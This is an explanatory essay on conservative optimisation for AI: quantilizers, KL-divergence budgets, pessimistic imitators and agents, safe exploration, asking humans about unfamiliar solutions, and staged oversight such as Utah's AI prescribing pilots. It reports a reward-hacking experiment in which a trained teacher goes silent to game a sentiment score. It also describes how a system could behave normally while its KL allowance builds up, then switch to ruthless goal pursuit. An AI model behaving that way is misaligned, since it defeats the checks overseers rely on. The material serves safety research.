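If the base policy causes a disaster once in a million attempts, a bound of 500 million times that rate is above 100%, so it doesn't limit the quantilizer's chance of disaster. To guarantee that the quantilizer's chance stays below 1%, the base policy's chance would have to be below one in 50 billion.

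The actual harm may be much lower than the bound. If harmful actions are no more common among the top-scoring actions than elsewhere, the quantilizer does no more harm than the base policy. The bound describes the worst case, in which the harmful actions score best, which is also what people fear when the score is flawed.

Spreading the risk over many attempts is only safer if people can discard the failed attempts before they do any damage. With q at one in a million, the quantilizer finds the cure once in a thousand attempts, so it needs about 693 attempts for an even chance of success. The bound on expected harm is a million times the base policy's for each attempt, and 693 million times for all of them together.

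An action can also be this rare without being strange. Suppose a cure requires 30 choices, and the base policy gets each one right half the time. It gets all 30 right about once in a billion attempts, though no single choice would seem unusual. Many of the new antibiotics similarly combined familiar parts in a new way. To find such a cure, a quantilizer that ranks whole plans has to loosen its limit on harm as much as it would for one bizarre action of the same probability. Applying the quantilizer to each choice separately gives no better guarantee, because the limits multiply. Thirty choices with q = 0.5 again allow harm to rise about a billionfold. This is one reason quantilizers do badly over repeated decisions, a weakness Taylor acknowledged.

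### Benefits that the score leaves out

Carey divides an action's true value into its score and a hidden part that the score leaves out. Taylor's guarantee assumes that the hidden part is never positive, so an action's true value never exceeds its score. If the hidden part averages −k under the base policy, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected score minus k/q.

The assumption matters because hidden benefits can offset hidden harm in the average. Suppose half of the base policy's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. These average to zero, so the base policy looks harmless. But if the harmful half scores slightly better, a 0.5-quantilizer will always choose from it and cause 1,000 in harm every time. Carey proves that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

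*When to use quantilization*, a forum post that develops the same analysis, lists conditions that a real task would need to meet. A result slightly better than a human's must be enough, people must have captured everything important in either the score or the demonstrations, and the system mustn't reduce the frequency of "astronomical, unseen positive impacts". The last condition is hard to confirm if the base policy includes scientists who occasionally discover, by chance, something valuable that nobody thought to include in the score.

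Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, the score rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, although the real aim was to hop along without falling. In another, a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the score on all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. But the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation on two of the tasks, including pinball, the only one that satisfied the theorem's assumption. On the hopping task, a quantilizer that learned from the best 1% of the demonstrations did much better than imitation.

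There were 3,835 demonstrations of hopping, so the best 1% was about 38 of them, and the best two in a billion would be none. To reach an action that rare, the base policy has to be a model that gives some probability to actions that aren't in the demonstrations.

### The price in nats

Developers of language models already use such base policies. They first train a model to predict text, much of it written by people, and then use reinforcement learning to make it more useful. To prevent large changes, they often penalise the KL divergence between the new policy π and the base policy β:

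KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a)/β(a)).

The sum runs over all actions, and the result is in units called nats. It is zero if the two policies are identical.

Suppose the base policy produces some result with probability p. The way to make that result certain with the least KL divergence from the base policy is to drop every action that doesn't produce it and keep the relative probabilities of the rest. Each remaining action becomes 1/p times as likely, so the KL divergence is ln(1/p). For the cure, this is ln(10⁹), or about 20.7 nats. Google estimated that a human would play AlphaGo's Move 37 one time in 10,000, which gives 9.2 nats for that move.

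| Chance of finding the cure | Largest q that allows it | Limit on the rise in expected harm | Smallest KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 million-fold | 0.013 nats |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 million | 100 million-fold | 1.7 nats |
| 1 in 2 | 2 in a billion | 500 million-fold | 9.7 nats |
| Certain | 1 in a billion | 1 billion-fold | 20.7 nats |

The formula is the same for good and bad results. A budget of 20.7 nats would also let a policy always commit a kind of misconduct that the base policy commits once in a billion attempts. Only the score steers the policy towards the cure, and people set the budget because they didn't fully trust the score.

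A KL budget is also a weaker limit than it may appear from the table, because it restricts only an average. A budget of one nat is enough to raise an event's probability from 10⁻²⁰ to about 2.4%. By contrast, a quantilizer with a q of about 0.37, whose KL divergence can't exceed one nat, can make that event at most 2.7 times as likely.

### Why an imitator can't rule out simple behaviour

All this assumes that the base policy can be trusted. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, point out that a language model used as the base policy only predicts what trusted people would do. Suppose people would never take a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of one in a thousand. A system that copies the model exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the model but an infinite one from the people. Training an imitator ensures at best that the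 model gives reasonable probability to what people do, so the model may still do things that people wouldn't.

Careful learning makes this worse in new situations. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as a candidate model of the people it imitates. A program of length n bits starts with a weight of 2^(−n), so shorter programs get more weight. The imitator then updates the weights on the evidence.

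For any program that predicts the people's behaviour well, there is a slightly longer one that follows the same rule until some event E happens, then switches to pursuing a goal ruthlessly. The two programs make identical predictions before E, so data from that period can't change their relative weight. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the longer program keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the shorter one. When E first happens, the imitator must therefore give at least that much probability to ruthless pursuit of the goal, even if the people would never behave that way.

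This is the basis of their main theorem. Suppose E has just happened for the first time. For any target value v below the best achievable, there is a policy π that does better than v and has

KL(π‖ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)] × ln 2.

Here ξ is the imitator and K is the length in bits of the shortest program for something. U is the goal, and vξ is the target multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code that searches for a good policy. (This is the bound that the proof gives. The theorem as printed is about twice as loose.)

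Thirty extra bits would use 20.8 nats, almost exactly as much as the cure. A real program for pursuing a goal would surely be longer. At 1,000 bits it would use 693 nats, so a budget just large enough for the cure would exclude it. But the program uses those nats only once, however long the system then runs. If developers allow a hundredth of a nat for each word or word fragment the system writes, the allowance reaches 693 nats after 69,300 of them. A system could behave normally while its unused allowance accumulates, then switch to pursuing the goal when something new happens.

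More training data barely helps, because it changes the bound only by making the simplest event that hasn't yet happened slightly more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem is about an idealised learner that nobody can build, and it matters most if very high reward requires doing something bad. But the difficulty is directly relevant to novelty. An imitator that gives some probability to a cure no scientist has thought of does so because it can't rule out behaviour it has never seen, and for the same reason it can't rule out misconduct.

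### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder version of this problem in Mixtral, an openly available language model. One copy of Mixtral played a student, and Mixtral also served as the base policy. The system in training played a teacher and earned reward when a separate program rated the sentiment of the student's replies as positive. The teacher had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens (words or word fragments).

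When allowed 20 nats of divergence from trusted behaviour, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and its empty replies earned half marks because they counted as neutral. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After that, silence was the obvious continuation of the pattern, so it added almost no divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more empty replies. A limit of 10 nats was too small to guarantee silence, but the teacher used nearly all of it to make silence more likely.

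The researchers asked another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to compare pairs of conversations.

| Comparison | Judged the better teacher | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

A policy 10 nats away from the base policy can consist entirely of conversations of a kind that the base policy would produce about once in 22,000 tries. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the real conversations in the training data had a teacher who repeatedly gave no reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". So the system had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the base policy, which models that behaviour. When the researchers doubled the conversations'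 length without raising the budget, empty replies became no less frequent under the 10-nat budget and more frequent under the 20-nat one.

The experiment was small, with three training runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the teacher had learned too little. It doesn't confirm that the highest-scoring behaviour is generally simple. But a budget of 20 nats, slightly too small to guarantee a one-in-a-billion cure, permitted behaviour unusual enough that training on the sentiment score replaced teaching with silence.

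### Taking the lowest plausible probability

Cohen and colleagues suggest a different base policy, a pessimistic imitator. It keeps the models of the trusted person that are plausible given the evidence, and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. The numbers below are invented.

| A physician's next action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
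| Prescribe the usual drug | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Change the dose | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Try a new compound | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The last column adds up to only 0.8, so the imitator asks the physician what to do the other 20% of the time. Like the closure, the rule requires unanimity.

If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. A limit on KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit measured from the person, and it rules out anything the person would never do. Designers can make the true model as likely to be included as they want by keeping models with smaller weights. But keeping more models also lowers the imitator's action probabilities, so the system has to ask the person more often.

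The new compound gets zero probability because one plausible model assigns zero probability to the physician trying it. If every plausible model instead assigned it a probability of one in a billion, the system could still choose it, with a penalty of at least 20.7 nats. The method therefore permits very unlikely solutions, but only if no plausible model rules out the trusted person producing them.

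Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits superhuman systems. They write that the paper has "no roadmap to A+ performance" but offers a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman" performance. They had no practical way to build the imitator, so their experiments don't test it.

### An agent that assumes the worst

Planning can be pessimistic too. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent with a mentor, a trusted person or policy that can act in its place. At each step, the agent does the following:

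1. It updates the probabilities of its world-models, which predict what it will observe and how much reward it will get.
2. It takes the most probable models until together they hold more than a share β of its belief, such as 95%.
3. It finds the plan whose worst expected reward among those models is highest.
4. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and works out how much reward the mentor would get in that world.
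5. If that exceeds the worst-case value of its own plan by more than a random margin, or if its own plan has a worst-case value of zero, the mentor acts. Otherwise the agent carries out the next step of its plan.

Their safety theorem concerns any event E that hasn't happened yet and that a computer could recognise within certain limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

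1 − (1 − β)/(c × w).

Here w is the weight the agent initially gives to the true model of the world, and c is the weight of a certain false model divided by w.

The false model makes the same predictions as the true one until E happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. Before E happens, the evidence can't distinguish the two, so the false model's probability stays at c times the true model's. If β is close enough to 1, the agent takes the false model into account. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either picks another plan or lets the mentor act.

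If the mentor would never cause a certain kind of disaster, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't either, even if its designers never described that kind of disaster or thought of it.

### Good firsts and bad firsts

The proof doesn't assume that E is bad, so E could be the first time a treatment cures someone of Parkinson's disease. A model that predicts zero reward forever after the first cure fits all the evidence, because nobody has ever been cured. The agent therefore probably won't produce that cure. Cohen and Hutter prove as a corollary that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably see no use in causing any particular unprecedented event that the theorem covers.

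The mentor may still produce the first cure. If rewards continue afterwards, that disproves the false model, which then no longer deters the agent. The agent could therefore help with later cures, but only after someone else has produced the first.

The agent can't avoid all novelty, because every moment is new in some respect. It can act only because β leaves out the least probable models. If the initial weights favour short programs, as they do for the ideal imitator, the protection is strongest against simple events. Suppose it takes 20 extra bits to describe the first cure. Then c is about one in a million. Even if the agent has learned enough to be practically certain about the rest of the world, 1 − β must be at most one in 100 million to guarantee a 99% chance that the agent won't produce the cure. The same calculation applies to a disaster that takes 20 bits to describe, so raising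 β enough to block the disaster also blocks the cure.

### Doing better than the mentor

Cohen and Hutter respond to the worry that such an agent is useless by proving that, in the long run, its expected reward is at least as high as the mentor's and its probability of deferring to the mentor approaches zero. The proof does not indicate how long this takes.

The agent can also do better than its mentor. In the paper's example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2, so the mentor averages 0.75. The agent will provably choose heads more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is.

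An observer who recorded the choices would eventually become 99% certain that they didn't come from a fair coin. Reaching that certainty is an unprecedented event, but it is consistent with the safety theorem, which allows the mentor to cause such events. For an agent with β very close to 1, the two results together imply that the mentor will usually make the choice that brings the observer to 99% certainty.

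The improvement in the coin example requires no new actions, since the mentor already chose heads half the time. For more complicated tasks, Cohen and Hutter offer only an informal argument. An agent that is 99% pessimistic should act on any pattern that is more than 99% likely to be real, given its evidence. They suspect that people miss such patterns very often, so the agent could outperform a human mentor by using patterns already in the data.

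That seems plausible for an agent that is 99% pessimistic. But the calculation for the cure required β to be at least 99.999999%, and an agent that cautious can rely only on patterns at least that certain. It might still improve a timetable or a bridge, where the relevant patterns are extremely well established. Biology has few such patterns, so the argument gives much less reason to expect a new drug.

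### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

The theorems show what a system may do while it stays close to a base policy, but not how far current training takes a system from its base model. Researchers have studied this with problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics exercises and programming tasks.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions of them trained with reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when given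 128 attempts at each.

The base model's correct answers don't seem to be lucky guesses. The researchers read its working for the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 out of 25. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem the trained model could. It also gave high probabilities to the trained model's answers.

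These improvements require little departure from the base model, by the earlier calculation. If the base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, making success certain takes 5.5 nats. A one-in-a-billion solution is much harder to learn, because reinforcement learning can reward only what the system tries. The researchers sampled eight answers to a problem at a time, so on average they would have had to return to the same problem 125 million times to see such a solution once.

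Yue and colleagues found that adding a small KL penalty didn't preserve the base model's breadth. The model trained with the penalty did about as well as the one trained without it when given one attempt, but much worse when given 128. They tested only one penalty strength, so others might behave differently.

*What Broke & Why* (November 2026) reports the same pattern. Reinforcement learning raised the score of Qwen3-14B, an open model, by 2.1 percentage points with one attempt, but lowered it from 0.667 to 0.633 with 64 attempts. Solving 20 and 19 problems out of 30 would give those two scores, so the drop might be a single problem.

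Other researchers argue that reinforcement learning can add abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reports that studies with artificial tasks, such as combining given numbers to reach a target, found large improvements in pass@k. The paper's explanation is that training makes the model reliable at small subtasks, which it can then combine into lines of reasoning that the base model lacked. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can produce abilities beyond the base model's.

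Both sides could be right. Suppose a solution has three steps, and the base model gets each one right once in a thousand attempts. It gets all three right once in a billion, so a model rewarded only for the final answer will almost never be rewarded. But if the model can practise each step separately, it needs only about a thousand attempts per step to get its first reward, and this training could make the whole solution common. The results may therefore depend more on the training problems than on reinforcement learning itself.

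Even the pessimistic findings leave room for useful solutions, because something can be new to people without being new to the base model. If a model would propose an unknown drug once in a thousand attempts, training can make that proposal common with a divergence of 6.9 nats from the base model. Yue and colleagues also found that training a small model on a stronger model's written reasoning can extend its range. The trained model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

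A stronger base policy therefore allows novel solutions with a lower limit on the rise in expected harm. If it raised the chance of the cure from one in a billion to one in a thousand, a quantilizer could find the cure half the time with q at one in 500, and the limit would fall from 500 million-fold to 500-fold. But that limit is relative to the harm done by the new base policy. People would have less experience with that policy, and it may also be more capable of producing ways to cause disease.

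## Can a system ask about unfamiliar solutions instead of rejecting them?

A pessimistic agent can hand control to its mentor when it is unsure, and MONA needs an overseer to approve every step. A system could also do most of its work alone and ask a person only about the unfamiliar parts.

In the Arbital article on conservative concepts, Yudkowsky suggests that a system could ask about unfamiliar solutions. Suppose a system has to make a burrito, and building it with a nanomachine would have fewer side effects than any ordinary method. A strictly conservative planner would reject the nanomachine. A planner that can ask would include it in the plan, flag that step as unfamiliar, and wait for a person to check it. It could also flag an unusual result, such as a burrito with an ingredient that was in none of the examples it learned from. Someone would have to review each new idea, but the system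 wouldn't have to abandon it.

Asking about unfamiliar solutions works only if the system doesn't flag too many of them. By Balestriero and colleagues' measurements, a system that described photographs by 20 features and flagged everything outside the convex hull of its examples would flag about three-quarters of ordinary new photographs. A reviewer with that many flags would probably stop reading them carefully. So people still have to choose which features are relevant, even if the system can ask.

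Flagging also misses dangers that look familiar, since a poisonous burrito inside the conservative boundary wouldn't trigger a review. Yudkowsky considers also flagging anything that is the only ordinary-looking instance with some special property the system was searching for. He warns that this second flag could be hard to define, because every event a system plans has at least one special property, which is that the system planned it.

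### A robot that avoids both lava and gold

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies a system that represents its own uncertainty but can't ask about it. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She scores each kind of ground but doesn't think of lava, so a robot that takes her scores literally may drive through it.

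The researchers' remedy is to treat Alice's scores as evidence of what she wants. Let w be a list of the true values of crossing a square of each terrain. The robot gives each possible w a probability proportional to

prior(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w).

Here φ counts the squares of each terrain that the robot crosses in training when it follows Alice's scores, so w·φ measures how good that behaviour would be if w were correct. β reflects how good Alice is at choosing scores, and Z(w) corrects for lists that would make every behaviour look good.

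The training maps contain no lava, so the lava count is zero for every route and the value assigned to lava doesn't affect the calculation. Training therefore leaves the robot as uncertain about that value as before. The robot then picks the route with the best worst case across the lists of values that remain plausible. Like the closure, this method requires a kind of unanimity, because a route that scores badly under any plausible list ranks low.

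In the experiments, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot could identify each terrain directly, the cautious version reliably avoided the lava and did much better than the literal one. The cautious version also avoided lava when it had only 50 noisy measurements of each square and no built-in way to recognise lava. Both versions did worse when Alice's scores relied on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. Such a classifier can easily label a lava square as the target.

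The cautious robot avoids lava because it avoids anything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would therefore also avoid "a giant pot of gold". They expect that the key to fixing this will be asking the designer follow-up questions.

A small example with invented numbers shows how much a system could gain by asking a question. The direct route to the target crosses one unknown square, and a detour avoids it.

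| The unknown square | Points for the direct route | Points for the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Lava | −5 | 3 |
| Ordinary ground | 5 | 3 |
| Gold | 15 | 3 |

A robot that compares worst cases takes the detour and gets 3 points. If it asks Alice first, it takes the detour only when the square is lava. If all three possibilities are equally likely, it averages about 7.7 points, so asking is worthwhile as long as the penalty for asking is less than about 4.7 points. It also never enters the lava, provided Alice knows what lava is and answers correctly.

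### Testing outwards from a safe start

A system can answer some questions itself by testing carefully. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) developed SafeOpt, a method for problems such as choosing the settings of an implant that stimulates an injured spinal cord. SafeOpt looks for the setting that most strengthens the muscles' response while trying never to use one that could be painful.

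People have to supply at least one setting they know is safe, a minimum acceptable score h, and a limit L on how quickly the score can change from one setting to the next. If tests show that a setting x scores at least ℓ(x), the system treats another setting x′ as safe when

ℓ(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h.

The system then considers two groups of safe settings: those that might be the best, and those that might, when tested, show that more settings are safe. It tests the setting with the most uncertain score across both groups, then repeats the process.

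Suppose a dial runs from 0 to 20, any score below 0 is harmful, and the score changes by at most 1 from one setting to the next. The true score rises from 0 at setting 0 to 3 at setting 3, then falls to −2 at setting 8. After that it climbs to 5 at setting 15 and falls to 0 at setting 20. The dial therefore has two safe regions, from 0 to 6 and from 10 to 20, with a harmful gap between them. The system starts at setting 1, and for simplicity its tests measure the score exactly.

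| Setting tested | Score | Settings this shows to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 to 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 to 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 to 6 |
| 6 | 0 | Only 6 |

The system can't show that setting 7 is safe, and it isn't. It therefore settles on 3 and never finds 15, which is much better. No other method with the same information could safely do more, because the tests would have given the same results if every setting above 6 were harmful. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tests a harmful setting and gets close to the best setting it can reach from its starting point, but they can't guarantee that it gets close to the best setting overall.

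The guarantee depends on L. If people set it at 2 in this example, the system can never leave setting 1. If they set it at 0.5, the test at setting 3 would appear to show that every setting up to 9 is safe, including the three harmful ones.

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a similar search that had no safety rule. On randomly generated problems, the unrestricted search found better solutions than any SafeOpt could reach, but it also tested some unsafe ones. On records of 351 stimulations in rats with spinal injuries, the unrestricted search soon chose a setting below the safety threshold, while SafeOpt safely explored much of what it could reach. Both methods also recommended films to a user who liked *Return of the Jedi*. SafeOpt's first four choices, which included *Star Wars* and *Stargate*, all scored above the threshold. By its fourth choice, the unrestricted search had recommended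 *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user rated below the threshold.

By answering one question, a person can help the system cross the gap to a region it could never have reached through safe tests alone. If a physician knows from other patients that setting 14 is safe, the system can start there as well. Setting 14's score of 4 shows that everything from 10 to 18 is safe, and the system soon finds 15.

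### When each step resembles the last

SafeOpt tests a setting before using it to justify the next one. Without the tests, a series of small steps can lead to something harmful. In the dial example, a rule that accepted anything one notch away from an accepted setting would get from 1 to the harmful setting 7 in six steps.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared many medical devices under a similar rule. Under its 510(k) process, a manufacturer can show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, which the agency may have cleared on the same basis. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, point out that many of the earlier devices had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness. Congress intended to require clinical data for high-risk devices, but a temporary exception from 1976 still covered 19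 types at the end of 2012.

One of these types was the metal-on-metal hip implant. The FDA cleared one model, the ASR XL, in July 2008 without a clinical study. Ardaugh and colleagues traced its ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades. A manufacturer could also claim equivalence to parts of several devices. The ASR XL's maker, DePuy Orthopaedics (2005), did this for a related cup that the FDA cleared in 2005, listing its own earlier metal cups, a competitor's hip system, and the heads and sleeves of another DePuy product.

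In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients with DePuy's ASR XL hip implant needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year. UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) quotes Redberg as saying that such implants can also release chromium ions into the blood, with unknown risks.

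Reviewers had to decide whether the implant was like earlier devices, but nobody had to find out how well it worked in patients. Even a device that its maker had voluntarily recalled could serve as the comparison. The history by Ardaugh and colleagues shows that asking a person about each unfamiliar step offers little protection if the person only compares it with the previous step. It can't show how often such chains of comparisons go wrong, because the authors picked an implant that they knew had failed.

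Regulators could stop the drift by comparing every new device with the original ones, but this would bring back the fixed boundary and exclude good new designs along with bad ones. They could instead require evidence from patients at every large step, which is slower but lets the boundary move.

### Loosening supervision in stages

Utah has been trying a staged approach with AI systems that prescribe drugs. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system scans a patient's face, reads a questionnaire and prescribes an acne treatment. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, describes three stages.

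| Stage | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation |

To move to the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state and must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. So the system gets more independence because of results in patients, which the makers of the hip implant didn't have to provide.

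The range of treatments the AI can prescribe stays the same as it gains independence. The company's clinicians handle any medication that isn't applied to the skin and any patient who doesn't improve, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) covers only the services in the company's proposal, and all parties have to sign any change to the agreement.

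The targets also suit familiar treatments better than new ones. If 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. If 500 patients have none, the limit is about 0.6%. That may be enough for acne creams with decades of clinical evidence, but not for a radically new drug. A system would also lose points for disagreeing with physicians, even if it chose a better treatment.

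Utah's other pilot, run by Doctronic, renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Physicians review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* cautions that the sample was small and that the physicians worked for Doctronic. The state has begun an independent review.

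The state's medical licensing board urged officials to stop the Doctronic pilot despite its safeguards, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*. The officials replied that they had consulted medical specialists and vetted the company's safety plan. If experts can't agree on how to supervise renewals of familiar drugs, they will probably find it harder to agree about new ones.

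### Asking which goal people meant

A system can also ask about the goal itself. Stuart Armstrong calls the underlying task "concept extrapolation", which means safely extending a concept to situations that its original definition didn't cover.

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death. People once defined it as the heart stopping, because everything else about death reliably followed. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and replace it. A police AI using the old definition would arrest heart surgeons for killing patients who would be out of bed the next day. A system has to notice when features that used to occur together no longer do, and then work out which of them matter.

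In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AI alignment podcast AXRP, Armstrong explains how this might work. Suppose a system learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The face and the word always match, so the system has no reason to distinguish them. If it later sees an unsmiling face with the word "happy", it can form two candidate goals, one about faces and one about words. The new pictures don't need labels, because they only have to show which features can occur separately.

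In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on a simple video game. A character starts at the left of each level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" were equally good descriptions of the goal. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the systems got no reward information.

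The researchers' system first explored 50 of the new levels, recording the opening 50 steps of each. From these recordings it produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to getting the coin and going right. It could show a person one picture for each goal and ask which was correct. It then practised with the chosen goal. The researchers tested it on 50,000 levels, along with a "prudent" version that pursued the average of the two goals without asking.

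| System | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained system | 59.13% |
| Prudent version | 65.42% |
| Version that asked a person | 71.70% |

The standard system did only slightly better than the program that always moves right, and in one level it jumped against the right-hand wall while the coin lay behind it. The prudent version did better, and one answer from a person added another six percentage points. Even with that answer, the system missed the coin in 28% of levels, though some of those failures may be due to monsters and lava rather than a wrong goal.

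This is encouraging for a conservative goal, because a person can often answer such a question without understanding the solution. The operators of a system that looks for a cure for Parkinson's disease could read descriptions of two healthy people, one who never had the disease and one who used to have it. They could easily say both count as successes, and the system could then ignore that part of the medical history. If it were unclear whether each of 20 such features mattered, there would be about a million possible goals, but 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions could distinguish them.

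The experiment leaves much unproved. It used a single game and an algorithm that Armstrong's company owns and has kept private. There were only two candidate goals, and one of them was right. In the interview, Armstrong says that even a picture of a digit has hundreds of features, so the number of candidates depends partly on which features people think matter. The system can't find the right goal by asking if every candidate leaves out something important, such as liver damage ten years after a cure. It also had to explore new levels before it could ask anything, which is harmless in a game but may not be in a hospital.

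Armstrong also believes that a system trained on videos of happy people could fairly easily identify real human happiness as a possible goal, if it understood the world well enough. But Armstrong adds, "I have not proven this result", and says that no theory shows that concept extrapolation must succeed or must fail.

### Can people judge what they don't understand?

Yudkowsky concedes that flagging unfamiliar solutions would have "the standard problems with user checking". A person who can recognise a coin may have no idea whether a nanomachine will do what the system claims. A solution that people understand well enough to judge might not be very new.

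Suppose that accepting a good proposal gains 1 point, accepting a bad one loses 1,000, and asking for a review loses 0.01. A system that decides alone should reject any proposal less than about 99.9% likely to be good. If it can ask a perfect reviewer, it should do so for any proposal more than 1% likely to be good, so it can propose far more new ideas.

Now suppose the reviewer approves every good proposal but also misses a share e of the bad ones. If a proposal has an even chance of being good, a review is worth

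0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × e × 1,000 − 0.01

points on average. This is positive only if e is below about one in 1,000. A toxicologist might manage that for a familiar type of drug, but it is hard to see how anyone could know that they had managed it for a new one.

A second reviewer helps if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently misses one in 100 bad proposals, together they miss one in 10,000, which is good enough. But if the second misses a fifth of the bad proposals that the first misses, together they miss one in 500, and the review does more harm than good. Two physicians with the same training may well have the same blind spots about an unfamiliar treatment.

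Repeated requests make it more likely that a reviewer will approve at least one bad proposal. If a system submits 100 bad proposals to a reviewer who misses 1% of them at random, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. That chance could be higher if the system learns which proposals win approval.

One reply is that people can test a result without understanding how it works. In the antibiotic research published in 2025, for example, Krishnan and colleagues only had to decide whether their molecules were safe to test in a dish, which is much easier than predicting which ones would stop the bacteria. The Lean proofs of 2026 are a stronger example because a proof checker can test an argument that no person has followed, although people still have to check the statement being proved.

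Staged trials extend this to solutions that people can't test fully in a laboratory. They limit how many people a mistake can hurt, but they reveal only harms that appear during the trial. In a 100-patient trial of the hip implant, about 13 patients would have needed another operation, compared with the normal three or so. That difference would have been easy to notice, but only after five years. Nolla's first two stages can be as short as four and eight weeks. That is reasonable for acne creams, whose long-term effects physicians already know, but a new kind of implant could pass both stages and still fail later.

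The third reply is that AI systems can help people review proposals. The best evidence for this so far also comes from Lean, but most proposals don't include a proof that a simple program can check. An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the system it reviews, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua warned in 2026. In Heath's 2026 experiment, the system with a learned overseer avoided hacking but rarely did its task.

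The Utah pilots add little to this argument. Their physicians review drugs they already know, so the pilots can't establish how well people would judge a treatment unlike any other.

These replies work best together, when people can try a solution on a small scale, see its effects quickly and stop if something goes wrong. They help much less with something like the strawberry machinery, which might do irreversible harm the first time anyone switches it on. If the reviewers can't understand such a proposal or test it safely, they may have to refuse it, as a conservative system would have. But they will at least know what they turned down, and can look for a safer way to test it.
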